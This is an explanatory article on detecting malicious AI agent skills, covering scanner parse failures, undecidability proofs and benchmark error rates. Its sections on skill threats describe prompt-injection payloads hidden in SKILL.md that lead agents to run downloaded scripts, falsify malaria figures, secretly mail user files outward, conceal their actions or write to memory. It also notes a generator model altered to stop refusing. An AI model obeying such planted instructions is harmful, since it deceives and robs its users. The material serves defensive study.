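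The third form of code is in SKILL.md. A Python parser can't read shell commands, so a scanner has to extract them and pass them to a shell parser. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a skill that poses as a checklist for reviewing code security. A comment in its SKILL.md instructs the agent to download and immediately run a script, and the same command appears in six other skills. Web pages that display the file omit the comment, but the agent reads it. A scanner that asks a Markdown parser for the file's code blocks would also miss the command, because the parser treats the whole comment as HTML, so the scanner needs to search the raw text too.

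### Files that the parser rejects

`ast.parse` either returns a tree for the whole file or raises an error, so one faulty line at the end of a long script leaves the scanner with no tree. Wang and colleagues note that syntax errors and tricks aimed at the parser easily break tools that insert their own code through the syntax tree. A scanner that only reads the tree depends on the parser in the same way.

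A file that the scanner can't parse may still run and do harm on the user's machine. Python also parses a file before running it, but not necessarily in the same way as the scanner.

| Why the scanner gets no tree | Why the code may still run |
|---|---|
| The file uses syntax newer than the scanner's Python | The user has a newer version |
| The file uses Python 2 syntax, such as `print "hi"` | The user still has Python 2 |
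| The code is too deeply nested for the scanner's memory limits | The user's Python has different limits |
| The file is a template with gaps | Another program fills the gaps and runs the result |

The first case can arise without bad intent. Python 3.10 introduced the `match` statement, so a scanner that uses Python 3.9's built-in parser rejects any file that contains one.

Many programs handle an error by skipping the file and moving on to the next one. In a scanner, this is dangerous. The skipped file contributes no findings, so the final report looks the same as if the scanner had read the file and found it clean. An attacker who can trigger a parse error would thereby switch off every check that needs a tree. The small checker can avoid this with a few more lines:

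```python
def scan(source):
    try:
        tree = ast.parse(source)
    except (SyntaxError, ValueError, RecursionError, MemoryError):
        return [(0, "not parsed")]
    finder = ChainFinder(3)
    finder.visit(tree)
    return finder.findings
```

The function returns a finding with its own label, `not parsed`, and 0 in place of a line number. An error during the visit should produce a similar finding, because the checker has then examined only part of the tree.

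The separate label matters because a parse failure is weak evidence of an attack. Projects that test parsers, for example, contain broken files on purpose. But the failure does mean that nobody has checked the file yet, so a scanner should set the severity according to the file's role. A parse failure in a package's `setup.py`, or in a script the agent runs on instructions in SKILL.md, should block installation until someone has looked at the file, while a broken example in a test folder can be checked later.

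The scanner can also retry with the parsers of several Python versions, or with an error-tolerant parser, which builds a tree around the faulty part. Text rules work on any file and can at least search for `exec` and `b64decode`. PyFEX avoids the problem by forcing execution inside the interpreter, so it has to run the program.

### Ordinary calls with harmful effects

Python's `shutil.rmtree` deletes a folder and everything in it. A build tool might call it to clear out old results, while a malicious skill could call it on the user's documents. In both syntax trees, the call has a plain name and one argument. With no decoder or `exec` involved, a scanner can identify exactly which function will run, but not whether the user wants the folder deleted.

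Wang and colleagues make the same point about ending a process, which a program may do at a user's request or as part of an attack. Their examples include Fsociety Locker, ransomware that connects to each shared drive on a network, encrypts the files there and demands money for the key. A backup program with encryption also connects to network drives and encrypts files, but the owner of the backup has the key. The calls for connecting and encrypting don't show who has the key.

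Backward data-flow analysis, which traces a dangerous call's argument to its origin, partly solves this problem. It can show whether a deletion targets a temporary folder that the program created a few lines earlier, which is routine, or a path built from the location of the user's home folder, which the scanner should report. A scanner can also compare the operation with the skill's description, since a calendar skill has less reason to delete folders than a disk-cleaning tool.

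The argument often comes from the command line, and in a skill the agent supplies it. The same script can clear a cache or delete a year's work, depending on which folder the agent names, and the agent may take that name from SKILL.md.

### Harm in prose addressed to the agent

The instructions in a skill can do harm without any malicious script. One skill in VirusTotal's October 2026 post queries health statistics from the World Health Organization. Its last line is an instruction to always report a value of 0 for malaria incidence in Nigeria, whatever the data show. Another skill helps with sales emails and includes an instruction to send a hidden copy of each message, along with the user's research file, to an outside address. Neither instruction contains Python code for a parser to analyze, and a scanner that looks for dangerous commands wouldn't find one.

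VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills submitted to it and classified 6,637 as malicious. About 4,100 of these (62%) contain no malicious code and carry their payload entirely in plain language. A scanner that recognised all malicious code and nothing else would therefore have a recall of only 38% on this collection.

The collection isn't a random sample of available skills. About 18.5% of the submitted skills count as malicious, whereas Liu and colleagues confirmed only 157 of 98,380 registry skills as malicious, or 0.16%. People are more likely to submit files they already distrust, and VirusTotal relied on its own automated pipeline, while Liu and colleagues read the code and logs by hand. VirusTotal's definition of malicious is also broad and includes a skill that merely makes the agent end every answer with a line advertising the skill's author. The 62% share might therefore differ among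 the skills people actually install.

Most of these instructions are in plain view. In 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills, or 1.4%, VirusTotal found that the author had hidden them from human readers:

| Where the instruction is | Skills |
|---|---|
| After a long run of blank lines | 56 |
| In an HTML comment | 28 |
| In or among invisible Unicode characters | 6 |

The blank lines, up to 825 in a row, push the instruction below the point where a reader would stop scrolling. They can also defeat a scanner that reads only the first part of a long file. Invisible characters can encode a hidden message, or sit between the words of a visible one so that a search for a phrase such as "API keys" fails.

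VirusTotal recommends normalising the text before any other check by collapsing blank lines, removing zero-width characters, and decoding or rejecting invisible letters. This takes little computation and works whatever the hidden instruction says, but it solves the problem only for the small group of skills that hide something. VirusTotal gives its counts as lower bounds because it included a skill only if the flagged instruction itself was hidden.

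A static scanner can search plain-text instructions for typical wording. Some malicious skills tell the agent not to mention what it is doing, and others have it write entries into its long-term memory, where they can outlast the skill. VirusTotal (2026) doesn't give a number for either because simple rules couldn't reliably separate them from legitimate skills, which also use words like "silently" and refer to memory files. A more dependable safeguard is to require the user's approval before any skill changes the agent's memory or configuration files. VirusTotal judges the meaning of instructions with a language model that reads the whole skill, starting with SKILL.md.

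### The cost of flagging everything dynamic

A strict scanner could flag every `exec`, `eval`, computed function name and load of compiled code, without analysing what they do. This would cover names the scanner can't resolve, and would have caught how fshec2 loaded its bytecode. It would also flag `dataclasses`, template engines, notebooks, plug-in systems and programs that use PyArmor. Even the standard library's `namedtuple`, which creates small record types, calls `eval` internally.

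The strict rule also misses attacks that use no dynamic code. AIR's skill contained an ordinary link, deleting a folder takes one ordinary call, and the malaria instruction is a sentence in English. If VirusTotal's figures roughly hold for other collections, most malicious skills would pass a ban on dynamic code.

Broad flagging can create a lot of review work, as a small company's test illustrates. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running NVIDIA's open source scanner SkillSpector, with its language model turned off, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scanner reported 276 findings of high or critical severity. They read all of them and found nothing malicious. Seven findings accurately described risky settings or outdated instructions, and the other 269 (97.5%) were false positives. At five minutes each, reading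 all 276 would take 23 hours. That excludes 5,174 further alarms from a single rule, which fired on every bundled JavaScript dependency in two plugins.

Many of the false positives came from documentation, test files and uninstall instructions, or from skills that quoted a typical attack phrase to warn the agent against it. The company's own security scripts also triggered alarms, because they contain the password patterns they are meant to block. Dynamic code was not the main cause. When used as a gate before installation, the same scanner stopped 9 of 10 malicious skills that the company had written for the test. This is encouraging, but ten home-made examples can't show how well it would work against real attackers.

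Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* shows a similar gap between alarms and attacks. In its scan, 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one critical issue, while manual review confirmed 76 malicious payloads. The remaining alarms aren't necessarily false, because a critical issue can be a dangerous mistake by an honest author. But blocking all 534 skills would have penalized many authors who meant no harm.

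The balance is better if the strict rule applies only to a skill's own scripts and not to the libraries they import. In the survey of software engineering skills, 13.6% contained executable code. A ban on dynamic Python in the skills' own files would affect at most about one in seven skills, and probably far fewer, since many scripts are in other languages or use no dynamic code. A company can reasonably ask a script's author to replace `exec` with an ordinary function call, or grant an exception after reading the code, but it can't ask the developers of Python's standard library to make the same change.

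Alfred and Bob's nightly scan raises an alarm only for findings that nobody has reviewed yet. Reviewers therefore check a template engine's `exec` call once, and if the engine's author or an attacker later adds another, the scan reports it as a new finding.

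## Why no static checker can settle every case

Better engineering can narrow these gaps by letting a scanner read more file formats, resolve more names and follow values through more code. But no scanner can predict the behaviour of every program, a limit proved almost four decades before Python was released.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) proved the general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can always determine correctly whether a given program has it. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Rice defined what a program does by the whole numbers it produces, but a harmful action can take the place of a number.

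The theorem applies only to questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether it will ever execute decoded data. Two programs that do the same thing must get the same answer to such a question, however different their syntax trees are. A checker can always tell whether a syntax tree has a `b64decode` call inside an `exec` call, because that is a question about the program's text.

### A perfect detector would solve the halting problem

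To see why the theorem holds for harmful actions, let printing stand for the harm. Suppose someone has written a function `will_print` that reads the source of any program and always returns an answer: `True` if the program would print something when run, and `False` if not. Another function could then use it:

```python
def halts(program):
    test = f'run_muted({program!r})\nprint("hi")'
    return will_print(test)
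```

The second line builds a small test program that runs `program` and then prints `hi`. `run_muted` stands for an interpreter, included in the test, that runs `program`, discards its output and returns when it ends, normally or with an error. The function `halts` only passes the test's text to the detector, without ever running the test.

| The program | The test | `will_print` returns |
|---|---|---|
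| Ends at some point | Reaches the last line and prints | `True` |
| Runs forever | Never reaches the last line | `False` |

So `halts` would determine whether any given program ends, which is the halting problem. Evans uses the same construction for viruses in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* and explains why the muting is necessary. Without it, a program that prints something and then runs forever would make `will_print` return `True`, and `halts` would wrongly report that the program ends.

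Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem. The proof imagines a program that does the opposite of whatever `halts` predicts:

```python
def contrary():
    if halts(source_of_contrary):
        while True:
            pass
```

This program loops forever if `halts` returns `True` and ends at once if it returns `False`. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` can't exist. A programmer could write every other part of `halts`, so `will_print` must be the part that can't exist. The same reasoning shows that no checker can always tell whether a program will delete a folder or send a password to a stranger.

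It can be very hard to tell what even a short program will do. Ten lines of Python can search for whole numbers that would disprove Fermat's Last Theorem and print `hi` if they find any. The program never prints, but knowing that requires knowing that the theorem is true, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

If a program is going to print, running it for long enough will show this. But no finite wait can prove that it will never print, because, as Evans notes, a program still running after a million steps may end one step later.

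### Cohen's contradictory virus

Fred Cohen, who did some of the first experiments with computer viruses, applied the idea to them directly. The argument appears in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and again in Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987). A virus in this sense is a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen supposes that a detector can recognise every virus by its appearance, and then describes a program that calls the detector on itself and infects others only if the detector clears it. With printing in place of infection, the program is:

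```python
def contradictory():
    if not is_harmful(source_of_contradictory):
        print("hi")
```

| `is_harmful` returns | The program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `True` | Ends without printing | False alarm |
| `False` | Prints | Miss |
| Nothing, because it runs forever | Waits forever without printing | No answer about a harmless program |

Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns raised two objections to this argument in *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*. First, Cohen's pseudocode passes the program itself to the detector. In many languages that would run the program first, which would call the detector again, and this would repeat endlessly. The argument therefore works only if the detector reads the program as text, as in the version above. Second, the infecting code plays no part in the logic. Replacing it with `x = 0` would give the same contradiction, so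 in their view Cohen proved something about programs in general and did not show that the example is a virus.

Passing the source easily answers the first objection. The second seems right about the logic, but it doesn't make a perfect detector possible. If the program contains working infection code, it is a real virus whenever the detector clears it, and Cohen had written such code. By Rice's theorem, any other action would work as well as infection.

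The self-reference is sound. A program can contain its own text without opening its own file, as programs that print only their own source code have long shown. It can also contain the detector, because the detector is a program too. Such malware would be unusual, though, because its author needs a complete copy of the detector and the result is certain to defeat only that one. Cohen concluded that any particular virus can be detected by a suitable detector, but that for any particular detector there is also a virus that defeats it.

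In 2000, David Chess and Steve White went further by describing a single virus that no detector identifies without error, where "a virus" means the whole family of variants it can turn into. When it spreads, it may replace one of its own subroutines with a random program, so for every detector, some variant contains that detector and does the opposite of what it predicts. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) quotes their practical conclusion that even an analyst with a copy of a virus can't always build a detector free of false positives. A detector can still catch every variant if it also flags some harmless programs.

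### Exact data flow is undecidable too

Perhaps a scanner could leave harm aside and only track where decoded data goes. This runs into a similar barrier:

```python
a = [""]
b = a if condition else [""]
b[0] = base64.b64decode(data)
exec(a[0])
```

The call to `exec` receives decoded data only if `a` and `b` are aliases, meaning that they refer to the same list. William Landi proved in 1992 that no algorithm can compute exact alias information for languages that, like Python, have `if` statements, loops, objects created at run time and recursive data structures, such as lists that contain lists. *The undecidability of aliasing* gives simpler proofs that no algorithm can always determine whether two names refer to the same object in some run, or whether they do so in every run. The second question is harder because no procedure can even list all the cases where the answer is yes.

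Designers of data-flow analyses usually avoid undecidability by assuming that a program can take either branch of any condition, as *On the Complexity of Flow-Sensitive Dataflow Analyses* explains. This assumption made the `has_icon` program in the discussion of taint analysis look dangerous. It doesn't make alias analysis decidable, because Landi's result holds even for programs in which every path can run.

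To track data exactly through function calls and data structures, an analyser would have to match each return with its call, and each value taken out of a data structure with the step that put it in. Reps, in *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis*, showed that no algorithm can do both exactly for all programs, so taint analysers have to approximate.

### Sound, complete and terminating

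An ideal checker would be sound, complete and terminating. A sound checker passes only harmless programs, so it misses no harmful ones. A complete checker passes every harmless program, so it raises no false alarms. A terminating checker always produces an answer in finite time. (Some authors swap the first two terms because they judge a tool by its alarms rather than by what it passes.) On any collection of programs, a sound checker has a recall of 100% and a complete one has a false-positive rate of 0.

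No checker can be sound, be complete and always give an answer, so every real checker lacks at least one of these properties. Giving up just one is easy. A checker can give up only completeness by flagging every program, or only soundness by flagging none. A checker that simulates the program and waits for the harmful action never gives a wrong answer, but it may never give an answer at all. It is harder to give up little enough that the checker is still useful.

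*What is static program analysis?* observes that an algorithm that can answer "I don't know" escapes the halting problem, if only because it could give that answer every time. In a 2002 message to the GCC mailing list, a compiler developer wrote that undecidability means only that a compiler writer's questions have the results yes, no and maybe. A compiler can leave the code unchanged when the result is maybe, but a scanner's developer has to decide whether to block the program, which protects soundness, or let it through, which protects completeness.

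The methods described so far make different choices:

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Terminating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree rules | No, they miss computed names | No, they flag template engines | Yes |
| Taint analysis | Only if it covers every possible flow | No, it includes impossible paths | Yes |
| Sandbox with a time limit | No, it observes only some runs | Yes, for the actions it records | Yes |
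| Sandbox without a time limit | No, it tries only some inputs | Yes, for the actions it records | No |

According to the lecture slides *Static Analysis and Dataflow Analysis*, dynamic analysis covers some of the runs that can happen, while static analysis, at least in theory, covers all of them and some that can't happen. Semgrep and Pysa fall short of full coverage because some of their default assumptions make them stop tracking tainted data. A sandbox alarm refers to something the program did, although the user may have wanted it.

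Cohen argued that even a perfect observer of a program's behaviour could do no better than a reader of its code. For example, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, but it does this only when given the right input. To predict when it will do so, a detector has to recognise that input by its appearance, which brings back the original problem.

### Constants as hard to recover as 3-SAT

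A checker may take too long to answer even a question that it can answer in principle. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda demonstrated this with compiled Windows and Linux programs in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007). They replaced constants, such as the address of a function, with code that always computes the same value but is hard for an analyser to recognise as doing so. The rewritten programs still worked, and advanced detectors that examined the meaning of code instead of its text failed to recognise malware rewritten this way.

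In the strongest version, an analyser that wants the exact value has to solve an instance of 3-SAT. This is the problem of whether some choice of true and false makes a formula true, where the formula joins groups of three with "and", for example:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

Four variables give 16 combinations to try, and each further variable doubles the number. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method. The argument doesn't depend on machine code, so it also applies to Python.

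Running the program avoids the difficulty because the computer calculates the value. Moser and colleagues therefore regard dynamic analysis as a necessary complement to static analysis. A static checker can instead report the value as unresolved, as it would a computed function name. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual formulas are easy to solve.

The assumed cost of that worst case fell in October 2026. Since 1999, theorists had worked with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

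2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The algorithm can also count a formula's solutions, so it can show that there are none. Anthropic also published a refutation, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The new exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant left out, it is still 0.97n for a million variables, and it falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. The formula therefore suggests little speedup in recovering any hidden constant that would fit into a script. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the algorithm brings nothing new for NP problems in general. 3-SAT remains NP-complete, and whether such problems have fast solutions is still open. The hypothesis can no longer support the claim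 that recovering a hidden constant takes exponential time, but the result of Moser and colleagues doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

### What the theorems leave open

These results don't mean that typical malware is hard to catch. To show that a detector is imperfect, a proof needs only one program that the detector gets wrong, and that program may be very odd. Evans stresses that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Rice similarly noted in 1953 that "special methods for particular functions" will exist. The PyPI package raw-tool had its decoder and its `exec` on a single line, and no theorem prevents a checker from finding that.

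The theorems also assume a precise definition of harm, such as copying code into another file or printing. They don't cover whether the user wants the action, a question that arises when a program deletes a folder or, in Evans's example, replaces advertisements in web pages.

Despite these theorems, a marketplace can reject every script that its checker can't classify and leave the author to write a clearer one. If the analysis behind the rule is sound, no harmful script gets through, and the only errors are rejections of harmless scripts that the checker can't classify. Cohen considered this kind of error a serious problem. Cautious estimates shut out some harmless information, and Cohen expected systems that rely on them to become less and less usable for sharing, until nobody could share anything.

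### Subsets of Python that a checker can decide

A marketplace could also restrict the language. The smallest useful subset is what the standard library function `ast.literal_eval` accepts, which is only constants and containers of constants, such as a dictionary of settings. Such text can't open a file or contact a server, so a checker can always determine what it does, but it can't compute anything interesting either. Cohen described a similar extreme, a system that can only display a file, where no virus can spread. He thought this might suit fixed databases and mail systems, but certainly not software development.

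A larger subset could allow calculations, conditions, loops and calls to a short list of approved functions. It would ban `exec`, `eval`, `getattr`, imports and new classes, and it would not let a program redefine an approved function's name. If no function on the list uses the network, no program in the subset can use it either, and one pass over the tree is enough to check this. A restricted interpreter can enforce similar limits at run time. The checker still can't always determine whether a program will reach a particular approved call, so a policy such as "may delete files, but only under certain conditions" can remain undecidable.

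Banning endless loops would not solve this. If the number of repetitions must be fixed before each loop starts, every run ends, and a checker can find out what the program does with one given input by simulating it. But whether any input leads to the harmful action remains undecidable, because there are infinitely many inputs. Rice noted in the paper's last paragraph that limiting the theorem to primitive recursive functions, the kind that such loops compute, doesn't bring "any improvement".

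Exact answers about all inputs become possible if the subset also limits the size of inputs and memory. The program then has a finite number of states, and a technique called model checking can in principle examine them all. The same is true of full Python on a real computer, whose memory is finite. In practice, there are too many states to examine unless the limits are much tighter, since even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2^131,072 possible states, a number with 39,457 digits.

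For agent skills, the ban on imports would probably be the most limiting rule. A script that fills in PDF forms needs a PDF library, which is written in full Python. The marketplace would have to either put the library's functions on the approved list and trust them without proof, or do without the skill.

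## What scanners catch and miss when measured

Impossibility proofs don't show how often a scanner errs on the skills people install, so error rates have to be measured on a large collection of reliably labeled skills. Guo and colleagues released MalSkillBench, which contains 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, in June 2026. At the time, the most prominent public set of malicious skills had only 157 samples.

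### Checking attacks by running them

Attackers had published 703 of the malicious skills (the wild samples), and another 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners. Two accounts published 569 of the wild samples, so the samples are too alike to test a scanner broadly. Guo and colleagues therefore had a language model generate the remaining 3,214 malicious skills.

The generated samples use three routes of attack. Code injection puts harmful code into a script or a code block. Prompt injection puts harmful instructions into SKILL.md and leaves any scripts harmless. A mixed attack has the agent prepare something, such as a downloaded file, that a script then uses. Combining these routes with 15 kinds of harmful behaviour and several hiding places gave 108 types of attack.

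For each sample, the generator received real attack material and a popular harmless skill to serve as the disguise. The attack material came from 3,026 malicious PyPI packages and 20,961 prompt-injection texts. The model, a version of Qwen3.5 altered so that it no longer refuses such requests, wrote the skill and listed the traces that the attack should leave, such as a server address or a file path. Each sample then had to pass a test:

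1. The coding agent OpenCode starts in a container with the skill installed and receives a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose.
2. A monitor records network connections, file accesses and new processes, including those of any program the agent starts.
3. A rule-based check compares this record with the expected traces. One match is enough for the sample to pass.
4. GPT-5.4-mini also reads the evidence. It can pass a sample that has no match if its confidence is at least 0.7.
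5. A failed sample goes back to the generator with the reason, for up to three more attempts.

Of 3,757 candidate samples, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for code injection but 75.8% for prompt injection, which works only if the agent follows the injected instruction. Labels for prompt injection are also less certain. These attacks leave no trace in the system calls, so whether a sample passes depends mainly on GPT-5.4-mini, which also passes samples where the agent recognises the attack and refuses.

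The benchmark's harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. Guo and colleagues treated them as harmless because they had passed the registry's own screening. If a few are malicious, the benchmark counts correct alarms about them as false positives.

### Recall and false positives

Guo and colleagues tested skill scanners as well as tools built for other purposes. The table shows a selection.

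| Scanner | Uses a language model | Recall | False positives out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | No | 15.4% | 49 |
| VirusTotal | No | 21.6% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | No | 28.7% | 82 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, static | No | 28.7% | 548 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | No | 35.6% | 384 |
| Bandit4Mal | No | 36.2% | 242 |
| SkillScan-Security | No | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 86.6% | 620 |
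| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Yes | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Yes | 98.4% | 937 |

Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised its recall from 35.6% to 92.7%, but nearly quadrupled its false positives. Sentry's scanner gained more recall with a smaller increase in false positives. Among the tools without a model, only SkillScan-Security found most of the malicious skills, but it also flagged well over half of the harmless ones.

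Bandit4Mal did slightly better than Cisco's static mode on both measures, even though its developers built it for Python packages. This is modest evidence for syntax-tree rules, but the two tools also check for different things. The GuardDog result is for its earlier Semgrep rules, not its current YARA rules.

Recall also depended on the route of attack. On the generated samples, Cisco's static mode caught 46.9% of code injections, 72.0% of mixed attacks and 18.7% of prompt injections. Mixed attacks were easiest to catch because many contain an explicit chain, such as downloading a file and running it. The benchmark has no category for encoded payloads, so its figures don't measure how well any scanner finds code that decodes a payload and executes it.

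Combining package scanners with prompt-injection detectors didn't solve the problem in tests by Guo and colleagues. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs that caught the most malicious skills also flagged nearly every harmless one. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught 5% of the malicious skills or less.

### VirusTotal's 66-point swing

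VirusTotal's antivirus engines caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the wild ones. The figures are compatible because wild samples make up only 18% of the malicious skills. VirusTotal flagged about 618 of the 703 wild samples and 851 malicious skills in total. That leaves 233 of the other 3,241, or 7.2%, and the overall recall is the weighted average:

(703 × 87.9% + 3,241 × 7.2%) / 3,944 = 21.6%

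With equal numbers of wild and other samples, the same engines would have scored about 48%.

The wild samples favor an antivirus service such as VirusTotal. Of the 703 samples, 609 deliver malware, usually through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of those. But it caught only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials. Guo and colleagues began their search with public reports of attacks, so antivirus companies had probably already seen many of the same files, which would not be true of a newly generated skill.

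Other scanners' recall also differed between the two sets. Snyk's rose from 28.7% on the full set to 77.2% on the wild samples, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports an even wider spread for AI-Infra-Guard running on the model DeepSeek-V4, from 9.5% on one dataset to 96.8% on another.

Neither of VirusTotal's figures is the true one, because each depends on which attacks were counted. The figure for attacks found in the wild describes a few large campaigns that defenders already know about. The figure for the full set covers many more types of attack, but the researchers, not attackers, decided how often each type appears in it.

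### Why package scanners do worse on skills

In the tests of PyFEX, GuardDog found 77.0% of the malicious PyPI packages, compared with 15.4% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench. One reason is that 1,300 of the benchmark's malicious skills, a third of the total, are generated prompt injections whose scripts are harmless by design. A scanner that only detects harmful code therefore can't exceed a recall of about 67%.

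Detection also depends on where the code is. Ryan and colleagues found that 86% of the suspicious code in malicious packages was in `setup.py`, a file that skills normally don't have. Some of the code injections in MalSkillBench are code blocks inside SKILL.md, which a Python scanner may not open. In most of the malicious skills found in the wild, the harmful program comes from a fake prerequisite outside the skill's folder.

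Unfamiliar code is a less likely explanation because the generator drew on real PyPI malware. But GuardDog's 15.4% is far below even the 67% limit, and an overall figure doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

Other package scanners failed in the opposite way, by flagging most of the harmless skills. Microsoft's OSSGadget reached a recall of 97.3% but flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless skills. The classifier SAP-DT reached 99.5% and flagged 3,858. Skills routinely install software, run shell commands and request access keys, which would look suspicious in most packages.

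### Detection by type of attack

Chen and colleagues measured how a static scanner performs on 16 types of attack. Their scanner, SkillsMetric, examines a skill in five stages:

1. Pattern density counts matches for more than 50 weighted regular expressions, relative to the skill's length.
2. Statistical anomaly compares entropy and similar measures with those of harmless skills.
3. Taint analysis looks for flows from a source through a transformation to a sink.
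4. Import anomaly looks for unusual combinations of modules, such as `urllib`, `base64` and `os`.
5. Capability mismatch compares the abilities that SKILL.md declares with the behaviour of the code.

The score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted sum of the results plus up to 10 bonus points when several stages react. A skill that scores 25 or more counts as detected.

The 266 malicious test skills are synthetic. Chen and colleagues made 199 by inserting attacks into real harmless skills and wrote the other 67 themselves. SkillsMetric detected 166 of the 266, or 62.4%. The table shows seven of the attack types. The last column gives the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which indicates how far chance could have moved the rate.

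| Type of attack | Detected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 26 of 28 | 92.9% | 77–98% |
| Payload hidden with RSA arithmetic | 25 of 28 | 89.3% | 73–96% |
| Plain-text command | 24 of 29 | 82.8% | 65–92% |
| Encoded payload | 13 of 29 | 44.8% | 28–62% |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 | 41.7% | 19–68% |
| Remote script | 8 of 29 | 27.6% | 15–46% |
| Host destruction | 0 of 11 | 0% | 0–26% |

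Base64 encoding disguised a payload better than RSA, a much more elaborate method. A likely reason is that harmless skills often contain base64, whereas RSA arithmetic needs long lists of large integers that stand out statistically. Hexora's developer had noticed the same effect with function names assembled from fragments.

The host-destruction attacks, which delete files or damage their permissions, use only ordinary calls such as `shutil.rmtree`, so none of the five stages flagged them. But this 0% detection rate is based on only 11 samples, and a scanner that detected 20% of such attacks would still miss all 11 about one time in 12. The reported 100% rate for supply-chain attacks is based on only two samples, both detected. Chen and colleagues also warn that the rates for individual attack types are uncertain.

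SkillsMetric flagged 2,414 (1.75%) of 138,133 real skills in a scan that covered their SKILL.md files but not their scripts. Most of the highest scores went to legitimate security tools, such as penetration-testing skills, which need the same commands as an attack.

### Recall against false alarms

A scanner can catch more attacks by flagging more skills, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills merged from public collections, including MalSkillBench.

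The best of the simple classifiers trained on the text of SKILL.md adds up learned weights for the words and word pairs in a file and flags the file if the total is above zero. When the skills were split at random into training and test sets, it had a recall of 96.5% and a false-positive rate of 9.4%. When three whole collections were held out of training and used as the test set, recall barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose to 62% (340 of 545 harmless skills).

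| Detector, on the three unseen collections | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, run locally | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |

The classifier had apparently learned the style of its training collections and classified unfamiliar styles as malicious. SkillFortify, an existing skill scanner, flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so on these collections an alarm was weak evidence that the flagged skill was safe. The other two scanners raised few false alarms but detected almost no malicious skills.

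These results are weak evidence about how well syntax-tree analysis works, because the scanners received only SKILL.md. The behavioural analyser in Cisco's tool was on but had no Python files to parse.

On the whole merged set, Cisco's scanner had a recall of 6.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.8% when Wang and colleagues counted only high and critical findings. When they also counted medium findings, recall doubled to 12.7% and the false-positive rate tripled to 2.5%.

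This scanner's scores vary widely between studies. Guo and colleagues gave it complete skills and measured a recall of 35.6% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. Truong-Le and colleagues set a cutoff for the number of alerts and measured a recall of 91% and a false-positive rate of 55% on a set of 140 skills. The researchers gave the scanner different files in some of these tests and defined an alarm differently.

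Scanners that rely on language models or agents still face the trade-off. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 42.85% to 53.68% for the ones it tested on SkillTrustBench, one of the merged collections.

### From 4,287 flagged skills to 157

The static stage used by Liu and colleagues flagged 4,287 of 98,380 registry skills, and they confirmed only 157 of those (3.7%) as malicious. They calculated that Cisco's Skill Scanner had a precision of at most 1.1%, even assuming it had caught all 157.

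Syntax-tree analysis could prevent some of the scanner's false alarms. Its code-injection rule matched any call to `compile`, including `re.compile`, which only prepares a regular expression. A checker that resolves full names can tell these functions apart. Other false alarms came from example commands in documentation, fake passwords in test files and routine Docker clean-up commands. To dismiss those, a scanner has to take the file's purpose into account.

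The figure of 157 is a lower bound. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they hadn't confirmed. They judged 1.9% to be attacks the sandbox had missed and 4.9% legitimate security tools. The other 93.2% contained code that waits for a condition, such as a date or a particular computer name, which didn't occur during the 60-second runs.

If all of this last group were malicious, the static stage would have a precision of about 95%, and about 4% of all the skills would be malicious instead of 0.16%. Liu and colleagues call the group "dormant malware" but describe its members only as potential threats, and they didn't observe any of them doing harm. Most of the flagged skills that did behave suspiciously in the sandbox but weren't confirmed as malicious turned out to be harmless tools. The 3.7% precision figure is therefore better supported, but the true precision could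 be well above it.

Only 15 of the 157 confirmed skills (9.5%) used code obfuscation, and base64 with `exec` accounted for 61.1% of the instances.

### Precision when malicious skills are rare

Half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, and on that mix Cisco's static mode has a precision of 78.5%. For any other mix, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

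precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

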